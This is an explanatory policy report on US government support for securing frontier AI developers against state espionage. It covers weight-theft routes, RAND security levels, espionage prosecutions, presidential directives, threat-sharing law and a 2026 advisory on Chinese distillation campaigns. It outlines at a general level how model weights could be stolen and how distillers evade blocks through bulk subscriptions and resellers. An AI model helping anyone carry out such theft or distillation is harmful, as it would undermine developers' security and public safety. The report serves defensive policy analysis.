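# Government roles in securing frontier AI developers against state threats

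## Why would a government help protect a private AI company?

Frontier developers are commercial firms that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are in the United States. They hold assets that foreign intelligence services want, and governments have started to help guard them. The tools governments use mostly predate AI: warnings, counterintelligence (work to detect, warn of and disrupt foreign intelligence operations), security clearances, guarded sites, legal duties, purchasing rules, controls on exports and ownership, and secrecy orders. All of these address state threats, meaning hacking, spying, recruitment or sabotage that a government carries out or directs.

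Companies normally pay for their own security. Supporters of government help for AI companies argue that no company can keep out a determined state by itself, and that a theft would harm the public more than the company.

### What there is to steal, and how

The most compact asset is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer and train away the developer's safeguards. The theft may go unnoticed because the developer still has its own copy. However, the thief needs advanced chips to run the model at scale, and the stolen copy becomes outdated as developers release better models.

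Research methods keep their value longer. RAND, a US policy research institute, has studied how to protect what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that drive AI progress. A developer can keep its weights in a few secure places, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and RAND judges them far harder to contain. A foreign company that learns how a rival trained its model can skip the failed experiments and apply the method to its own next model.

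A state may also want access to a company's staff and plans. Engineers have passwords as well as knowledge, and a foreign government could learn from the company's plans which capabilities to expect and when. An intruder who can change files could also sabotage a model.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), identified 38 distinct ways to get at weights, which Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI’s Brain*, a law firm's summary, lists under nine headings. For a general reader they reduce to a handful of routes:

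- **Network intrusion.** The attacker runs code on the developer's machines through a software flaw, or signs in with stolen credentials.
- **Suppliers.** The attacker tampers with hardware or software that the developer buys.
- **Physical access.** Someone enters an office or data center, or leaves a device there.
- **Recruitment.** A foreign service pays an employee, or gets its own candidate hired.
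- **Coercion.** A foreign service threatens an employee, or relatives within its reach.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, does not require a break-in. The US government issued an advisory about it in 2026.

### How much protection is enough

Nevo and colleagues proposed five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker that a system should be able to stop.

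| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
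| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The 2024 report held that developers would need help from the national security community to reach SL5, largely because of how that level is defined. Attackers at that level have expertise years ahead of anything public, so the best commercial defenses guard against older methods. Most of the people who know the newer methods work in intelligence agencies. Such attackers can also tap communications networks and pressure suppliers under their own government's legal cover. A company cannot check job applicants against intelligence files or find out on its own what a foreign service is planning.

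It is hard to say how secure developers are today. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights from the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker could offer only a personal estimate because the answer is "not publicly stated anywhere." The stricter security standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025 covered attacks by criminal groups and corporate spies but not by state programs that single out the company with novel attacks, which implies roughly SL3 at best. That statement is a year and a half old, and developers have added defenses since. Still, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which tries to turn the top level into concrete requirements for data centers, is only in its first revision, and engineers are still working out what SL5 would require.

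### What attempts are on the public record

Only the case of Linwei Ding has reached a verdict. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). They raised the number to more than 1,000 in a later indictment. The files described Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. There is no sign that they included model weights. While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese technology company, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large models.

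In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the case as theft for the benefit of China. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found the proof insufficient. The evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government," he wrote in the order that MLex published with *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

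The theft convictions, which each carried up to ten years in prison, stood. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions covered five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

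The courts have established a theft by Ding, an insider with business ambitions in China, but not that the Chinese state was behind it. The distinction matters less to a company's security staff than to a court, because the same controls on copying would have stopped Ding whatever his motive.

Two further cases have so far led only to charges. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that camera footage placed Alfozan, who was not authorized to enter the room, near it about six times in a month. OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication of improper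 access to weights, source code or customer data.

The complaint gives no purpose for the recordings. Prosecutors later argued that Alfozan might flee, pointing to frequent contact with an unnamed Saudi royal (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026) and alleging that a Saudi military official had bought the family's plane tickets home (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). The reported charge does not allege work for a foreign state. In November the defense told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). The judge allowed release on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors were trying to revoke by early December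 (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

The other pending case does allege state direction, though the target was not a frontier developer. In November 2026 a federal grand jury indicted a Russian national for stalking employees of Palantir, a defense software company, as an unregistered foreign agent, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, reports that the suspect, Igor D'iu, allegedly photographed laptop screens in cafés near the company's office and carried Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could operate remotely. The handlers allegedly gave him profiles of employees with home addresses, relatives and "strengths and weaknesses," and he knocked on doors dressed as a delivery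 driver to check who lived there. He is also alleged to have followed one woman by car for nearly 30 miles, until she called the police, and to have received three cash payments of $15,000.

D'iu told investigators that the handlers had chosen the company because it was helping Ukraine. The filings do not show whether the operation captured any data. The case matters for AI developers because the method was cheap, bypassed the company's own network and reached employees at home, where office security does little to protect them.

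Outside court cases, the only evidence comes from reports and companies' own accounts. According to a New York Times story relayed by TechSpot, unknown intruders got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023 and read discussions of its technology but did not reach the servers that held its source code. Fortune (2024) carried OpenAI's account of an unsuccessful attack in which a suspected China-based group posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to staff. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more of them, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Constantin also lists an incident at the chipmaker Nvidia among the events that made state espionage a concern in Silicon Valley.

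None of these episodes involves stolen frontier weights. That is only slightly reassuring, because a top intelligence service that copied a model would try to leave no trace, and the public record overrepresents amateurs and people who got caught. The record does support concern about insiders and about staff outside the office.

### Who bears the loss

When a state steals from an AI developer, part of the damage falls on people who have no say in the developer's security budget. The developer may lose some sales, but its country may also face a rival that has better cyberweapons or can build the next model sooner. Economists call this kind of damage to others an externality.

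Suppose a theft would cost the developer $100 million and the country as a whole, including the developer, $1 billion. Without protection, the chance of a theft is 30 percent. A basic security program costs $8 million and lowers the chance to 20 percent. That saves the developer $10 million on average, so it buys the program. An advanced program costs another $50 million and lowers the chance from 20 to 5 percent. This saves the developer $15 million on average and the country $150 million. The developer declines the advanced program because it costs more than it would save the company, and the country forgoes a benefit worth three times the cost.

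Let p(s) be the chance of theft when the developer spends s on security, and let X be the developer's own loss from a theft. The developer stops spending when one more dollar of security saves it only one dollar in expected losses, or −p′(s)·X = 1. If the country's loss is ten times the developer's, the country would want spending to continue until −p′(s)·10X = 1. The factor of ten is an assumption, and the argument fails if the true figure is close to one. Secrecy probably widens the gap between what the developer spends and what the country would want it to spend, because customers cannot reward security that they cannot see. TechSpot reported that OpenAI did not disclose the 2023 intrusion, on the grounds that no customer data was involved.

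One worry is that free protection makes companies careless. In the same example, suppose the government supplies the advanced program for free, and that program lowers the risk to 8 percent on its own and to 5 percent alongside the basic program. The basic program now reduces the developer's expected loss by only $3 million and still costs $8 million, so the developer drops it. This saves the developer $8 million in spending but raises the country's expected loss by $30 million. The country is still better off than with no public help, but less so than if the developer had kept the basic program. The usual solution is to make help conditional on the company's own spending.

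AI developers already spend money on security. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" and has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has former intelligence staff who watch for internal risks. This spending shows that developers have a private incentive to protect themselves, but not that the incentive is large enough.

Underinvestment in security does not by itself prove that taxpayers should pay for it. A government could instead require developers to buy advanced security programs, or make them liable for thefts. Neither measure would supply things that companies cannot buy, such as intelligence on foreign operations or the power to search and arrest, and the case for direct help is strongest for these.

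### Which US bodies can help

Several agencies hold those powers, many of which apply only if a company asks for help, signs an agreement or takes on classified work.

| Body | What it may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts foreign communications, warns of foreign hacking, advises on network defense | Has no general authority to monitor a US company's networks |
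| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates spying and hacking inside the country, warns targets, makes searches and arrests | Often learns of a problem only when the company reports it |
| Director of National Intelligence | Coordinates the intelligence agencies, issues threat assessments, sets clearance policy | Has no police powers |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Publishes alerts, scans for weaknesses, helps after a break-in | Gives most of its help on request |
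| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) | Vets people for clearances, inspects companies that hold classified information | Reaches companies only through classified work |
| Energy Department | Runs the national laboratories, guards nuclear weapons secrets, can test models for nuclear risks | Has little authority over commercial AI in general |
| Commerce Department | Licenses exports of controlled technology, including its release to foreign nationals inside the country | Controls transfers but does not guard companies |
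| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within Commerce | Tests models with developers, writes technical guidance | Works through agreements and is not a regulator |

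## What have US presidents ordered agencies to do?

A US president can give federal agencies tasks and deadlines by signing an executive order or a memorandum, but imposing new duties on private companies generally requires an act of Congress. Presidential directives on protecting AI developers therefore mostly instruct agencies to make offers that companies may accept or decline. Joe Biden issued one of the four main directives, and Donald Trump issued the other three.

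| Directive | Main task bearing on developers' security | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25), October 24, 2024 | Track foreign spying on the AI sector and study weak points in its supply chain | 90 days for a review of priorities, 180 for the study | Trump replaced it in June 2026 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Work with developers against hackers and insiders | None | Still administration policy |
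| Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | Set up a voluntary program for testing models with strong hacking abilities | August 1, 2026 | In force, with the program's rules unpublished |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), June 5, 2026 | Offer security partnerships to willing companies | October 3, 2026 | In force, with the outcome unclear |

### From intelligence priority to partnership

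Biden's memorandum made foreign operations against the US AI sector a top priority for intelligence collection. It also directed agencies to give developers timely information about hacking and spying, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024). Agencies cannot intercept and translate everything, so their priorities affect whether anyone looks for foreign plans to steal from AI companies. Officials told The Record that competitors, chiefly China, had already used espionage to steal US technology.

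Besides hacking, the memorandum covered what Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes as "gray-zone methods" of acquiring technology, which do not trigger a clear legal response. An investment that lets a foreign buyer see a company's research might be one example.

Biden assigned two studies. The National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) were to review whether US intelligence priorities did enough to identify threats to AI companies. ODNI was also to work with the Defense and Justice Departments and others to find points in the AI supply chain that a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise, according to a summary by R Street, a think tank. Both deadlines fell after Biden left office in January 2025. Results of this kind are normally classified, and it is unclear whether the agencies finished the work.

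The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect their AI from hackers, insiders and other threats. It also proposed standards for high-security data centers and a center for sharing threat information, called the AI-ISAC. Because these were recommendations without deadlines, it is hard to say whether any agency fell short.

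NSPM-11 gave named officials a deadline. Most of the memorandum concerns getting AI into military and intelligence work faster, but one paragraph deals directly with protecting developers. In White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the defense and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies." The partnerships may include:

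- sharing threat intelligence and running mock attacks together;
- help with vetting personnel;
- security research that companies cannot do alone;
- better physical and digital protection for data centers;
- technical support like that given to defense suppliers.

NSPM-11 makes the broadest offer of help of the four directives, including things that a company cannot buy. But every item is optional for both the agencies and the companies. Biden directed agencies to pass on threat information, whereas under NSPM-11 a partnership "may" include sharing it.

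NSPM-11 also rescinded Biden's memorandum. The public text of NSPM-11 requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collection on foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States, but contains no equivalent instruction about foreign operations against US developers. The change may be smaller than it looks, because agencies set their detailed priorities in other documents and NSPM-11 called for a classified annex that could address those operations.

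It is unclear which companies, if any, have entered a partnership since the October deadline. The closest public result is a warning about Chinese companies distilling US models, which the NSA (2026) released with the FBI and CISA on September 8. The NSA's announcement does not link the warning to NSPM-11. The memorandum lists distillation as a threat, but a public warning is much less help to a company than vetting its staff or guarding its data center would be.

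### Early access to new models

The June 2 executive order is better known than NSPM-11 but has a different main subject. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from general release, and other developers were building similar ones. Officials wanted to examine such models early. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting top AI executives.

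Under White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA had 60 days to design a process with several steps:

1. Agencies create classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."
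2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day window comes before the limited release to partners, which may come well before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on September 1, the government could have it from August 2. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) and other news accounts describe the window as a review before public release, which understates how early the government could get access.

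Under the order, developers may provide this access "subject to appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" and related requirements. The most natural reading is that these requirements bind the government bodies that receive the model and protect the developer from leaks. They do not require a developer to secure its own offices, staff or weights, so a company with weak security could take part in every step without improving its security.

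The order's protection for developers is limited. It creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer whose model leaked from an agency would have to rely on a contract or another law. Trump stated a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the order's section on crime is about people who use AI to break into computers and gives no specific instruction on thefts from AI companies.

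### What the August deadline produced

An administration official said on August 3 that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Conner's unanswered questions included which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

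The agencies therefore formally met the deadline, but outsiders cannot tell how much they achieved. Publishing the hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train models to pass them, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret but not the whole framework. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. The government could also publish its general rules for storing and deleting models without revealing much.

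The secrecy may have spread to civilian testing too. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd raised reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

### How voluntary is it?

The order explicitly rules out using its testing section to create a mandatory license for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that Trump could not have created one anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it and courts would quickly block the attempt.

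Critics reply that the government has other ways to get what it wants. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the program "de facto" licensing. It noted that in June the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the limited release and the government vetted the recipients. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

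The June events show that the administration could influence releases, but they are weak evidence about the framework because agencies had not yet finished it. The limits on GPT-5.6 lasted only until July, when OpenAI released the model publicly. More importantly, both disputes were about who could use a model, and neither shows officials using the same pressure to make a developer improve its defenses against spies.

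### The Super Intelligence Force and the NSA

On October 4, 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States in the lead, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

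Clayton was already one of the officials responsible for offering security partnerships under NSPM-11, so the appointment could help that work. But the new role covers technology and economic policy broadly (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), and its announced purpose does not mention protecting AI companies from theft. Days earlier, six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and that accord also relies on the companies to police themselves.

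The NSA may already be doing more than the published directives suggest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. The article says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models," which it does not name, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. It also says that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration asked them to pause that work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it.

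Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA replied that it was not slowing AI and disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause encryption research. This may conflict less with VandeHei's account than it seems to, because VandeHei attributes both the request and the rejected models to the administration, not specifically to the NSA. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the agency was separately considering limits on AI cryptography work. VandeHei's account is a serious lead, but it names no models or documents, so it does not establish how often the government has held a model back.

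### Could early access make theft easier?

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service or running a version inside a government system.

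If agency staff use the company's service, the weights stay where they are. A spy who stole a staff member's login could query the model, and perhaps distill it, but could not copy the weights. If the agency runs the model itself, the weights could also be stolen from its computers. Classified networks are harder to break into than most corporate ones, but the NSA has had serious losses. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA.

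Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a spy steals the weights from the developer in the month before release, and a 0.2 percent chance of theft from a government copy. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.98 × 0.998), or about 2.2 percent. The government copy adds risk even though it is ten times less likely to be stolen. To offset this, the government would have to help the developer cut its own risk from 2 to about 1.8 percent.

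One good warning about a compromised supplier or employee could be valuable to a developer, but the June directives do not tie such help to government access. The executive order provides for access without promising the developer any help with its security, and NSPM-11 offers help without requiring the developer to meet any standard in return. A developer could therefore give the NSA an early copy of a model and still turn down help with its own defenses. Companies with the weakest security may be especially reluctant to let officials examine it, so a voluntary offer may not reach those that most need help.

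## What threat information do agencies and AI companies share?

Agencies may offer threat intelligence, among other help, under NSPM-11. A US agency may learn through its own spying that a foreign intelligence service is targeting an AI developer, but the developer can respond only if the agency gives it information it can use. Developers also share information with agencies, because they see attacks on their own systems that no agency can see.

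### How a warning reaches a company

Suppose the NSA has secretly gained access to a server that a foreign hacking group uses, and its analysts find signs that the group is breaking into a US AI developer.

1. The analysts work out who the target is and write a classified report. This can take days, because the server may show only a numeric address or a stolen password.
2. Officials decide what they can release. If they said exactly which files the group had copied, and the group heard of it, the group might realize that someone was reading its server. They therefore cut the report down to indicators: internet addresses that the group uses, signatures that identify its malicious files, and a short account of its methods.
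3. The FBI or CISA contacts the company and has to find someone there who believes the warning and has the authority to act on it.
4. The company's security staff compare the indicators with their records. If the company keeps network records for 90 days and the break-in happened five months ago, they may find nothing.
5. The company reports any match, along with new addresses or files that it found, and the agency can warn other targets. Company lawyers may advise against this step.

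The indicators that agencies can safely release tend to go out of date fastest. A hacking group can rent a new internet address within hours, and a small change to a malicious file gives it a new signature. Methods are harder to change, but describing them in detail reveals more about how the agency discovered them. If a warning takes three weeks to arrive and the group changes servers every two weeks, blocking the listed addresses achieves little, although old records may still show a past visit from one of them. Company staff with security clearances can read a fuller version, but they may not be allowed to share it with the engineers who have to fix the problem.

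The delivery of a warning can also fail. In September 2015, an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers had broken into its network. The call reached a technical support contractor who was not sure the caller was really from the FBI, and the hackers stayed in the network for months.

### Which channels exist

The NSA's AI Security Center is the channel closest to the intelligence. The NSA set it up in 2023 inside the part of the agency that works with private companies. The center has worked with CISA, the FBI and allied agencies to publish advice on running AI systems securely. The public does not know what the center tells individual developers about foreign operations.

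The NSA said on December 8, 2026 that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" US AI companies' "models, research, and people," and that it was working with the companies to defend against this. The statement, quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), describes the aim of the work but not what the agency gives the companies. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agency appeared to be responding to stories about pressure on cryptography research, so it had a reason to present the relationship as helpful. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow that research. The statement is good evidence that the NSA considers the threat current, but weak evidence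 that its warnings have stopped anything.

CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which agencies and companies prepare for and respond to hacking. In January 2025, CISA issued a voluntary playbook that explains how members can share information about incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, what protections apply, and what CISA does with the information (CISA, 2025).

CISA's capacity has since shrunk. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said the agency was sending fewer alerts and blamed lower "staffing and dollars," according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House also left CISA out of the task force.

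The AI-ISAC, the sharing center proposed in the AI Action Plan, would connect AI companies with each other and with the government. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, knew of no completion date for the center. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen also said a draft memo was going through the agencies and that the government wanted to get the design right so that companies would not build a parallel group.

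There is no sign that the center has opened since, and it is unclear which companies would belong. In the summer, outsiders were still proposing ways to fill the gap. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an AI "threat fusion center." A report covered in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) urged the government to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency.

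Developers also exchange information without the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities, and weaknesses in their models. The forum can work faster than a government body because its members don't have to declassify anything. However, they know less about foreign operations than the NSA does, and most companies that resell access to models do not belong to the forum.

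### What the 2015 Act protects

A company that reports an attack risks being sued by customers over data in the report, and a journalist could obtain the report through a records request. Competitors that share information about attacks with each other risk an antitrust case. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often shortened to CISA 2015, not to be confused with the agency CISA) to reduce these risks.

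The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with the government, for a cybersecurity purpose, despite other laws that might forbid it. It gives them several protections:

- Nobody can sue a company for sharing that follows the Act's rules.
- Companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging threat information.
- The government must withhold the information from public records requests.
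- Sharing does not forfeit trade-secret protection or legal privilege.

In return, a company must check for personal information not directly related to the threat and remove any that it knows identifies a specific person. The Act does not require anyone to share information or to act on a warning.

AI developers are generally protected from lawsuits over their reports to the government only if they submit them through the Department of Homeland Security's system. A developer that reports first to the NSA keeps other protections but may lose this one, even though the NSA probably knows more than the department about foreign intelligence services.

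Second, the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. If a Chinese company buys ordinary subscriptions and trains a model on the answers, a lawyer could argue that it has broken only those terms. The case for protection is stronger if the company also used fake identities or tricks to get past safeguards. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but that the law would "absolutely" benefit from new ones for distillation.

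Third, the Act does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. Developers could come close to doing both if they share the names of suspected distillers and then all block them. They would be safer sharing technical traces and deciding separately whom to block.

The Act's biggest current weakness is that it keeps expiring. It first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) reports "a handful." A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 moved the end date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). On December 8, House lawmakers added another extension to a bill that would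 fund the government through March 19, but Congress had not yet passed it.

A longer renewal has support from both parties and the Trump administration. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it because he wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressuring social media companies over users' posts. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, says Paul is confusing the law with the agency. Paul is about to lose the chair because Democrats won the Senate, so a longer renewal may be easier in 2027.

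It is hard to say how much damage the uncertainty has done. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups pressed Congress in November to extend the protections, but these groups benefit from the law. Daniel, who also supports renewal, had not seen "too much change" in sharing among existing participants, but he thought the uncertainty might discourage organizations from starting to share or expanding their efforts. If so, it could affect AI developers more than banks, which have exchanged threat information for decades.

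### The distillation warning of September 2026

Most warnings to companies are private, but in September NSA, CISA and FBI published one. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from US models. The agencies listed the models each company allegedly used. Moonshot, for example, allegedly trained its Kimi-K3 model on a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

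The agencies also alleged that the companies got access by buying premium subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among developers, and sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations," which hid where the requests came from. They said that when a US company blocked one route, software switched to another.

A developer could use the warning to look for the patterns the agencies described, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. It could also quietly give suspected distillers less useful answers. Finally, it could compare its findings with those of other developers, cloud companies and resellers, since a campaign spread across many services may look harmless to each one.

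Comparing payment traces with other companies is valuable because distillers are rare among customers. For example, a developer might have a million business accounts, of which 500 belong to distillers. If its detector caught 90 percent of the distillers but also flagged 1 percent of honest customers, it would produce 450 correct flags and 9,995 false ones, so only about 4 percent of flagged accounts would be distillers. If payment traces from other companies cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent, there would be about 100 false flags, and around 82 percent of flagged accounts would be distillers.

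False alarms matter more when a developer secretly worsens its answers to suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies advised against telling suspects, who could then find a way around the change, but wanted safety researchers and outside evaluators to know about it. SecureWorld notes that heavy business use and model testing can look much like distillation. Honest customers may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers.

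SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not say who should organize the sharing or what legal protection companies would need. In an April memo, the White House had promised to share information about distillation and help companies coordinate, which left Lawfare's contributors "underwhelmed." The September warning gave much more detail than the memo but did not set up a new channel for sharing information.

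The public warning also came almost two years after the first campaigns, which the agencies date to late 2024. MiniMax, by contrast, allegedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Developers can learn about a method from a warning this slow, but they can't use it to block the accounts currently in use.

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. This may only be a dating error, and it does not refute the broader accusation. The agencies also say that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them. SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the document that the government did so.

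China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. A spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that US companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the warning as "smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry defended distillation in general, but its reply did not address the alleged fake accounts and hidden routes. Its point about double standards is stronger, since US developers face lawsuits for training on other people's copyrighted work (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*).

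### Does sharing help?

Government auditors have mostly examined sharing programs for other industries, and their findings are discouraging. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviewed Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system that CISA and its partners use to exchange threat indicators. It found that the number of indicators exchanged fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major federal contributor stopped sharing over security concerns. An earlier review by the same office found that many indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them.

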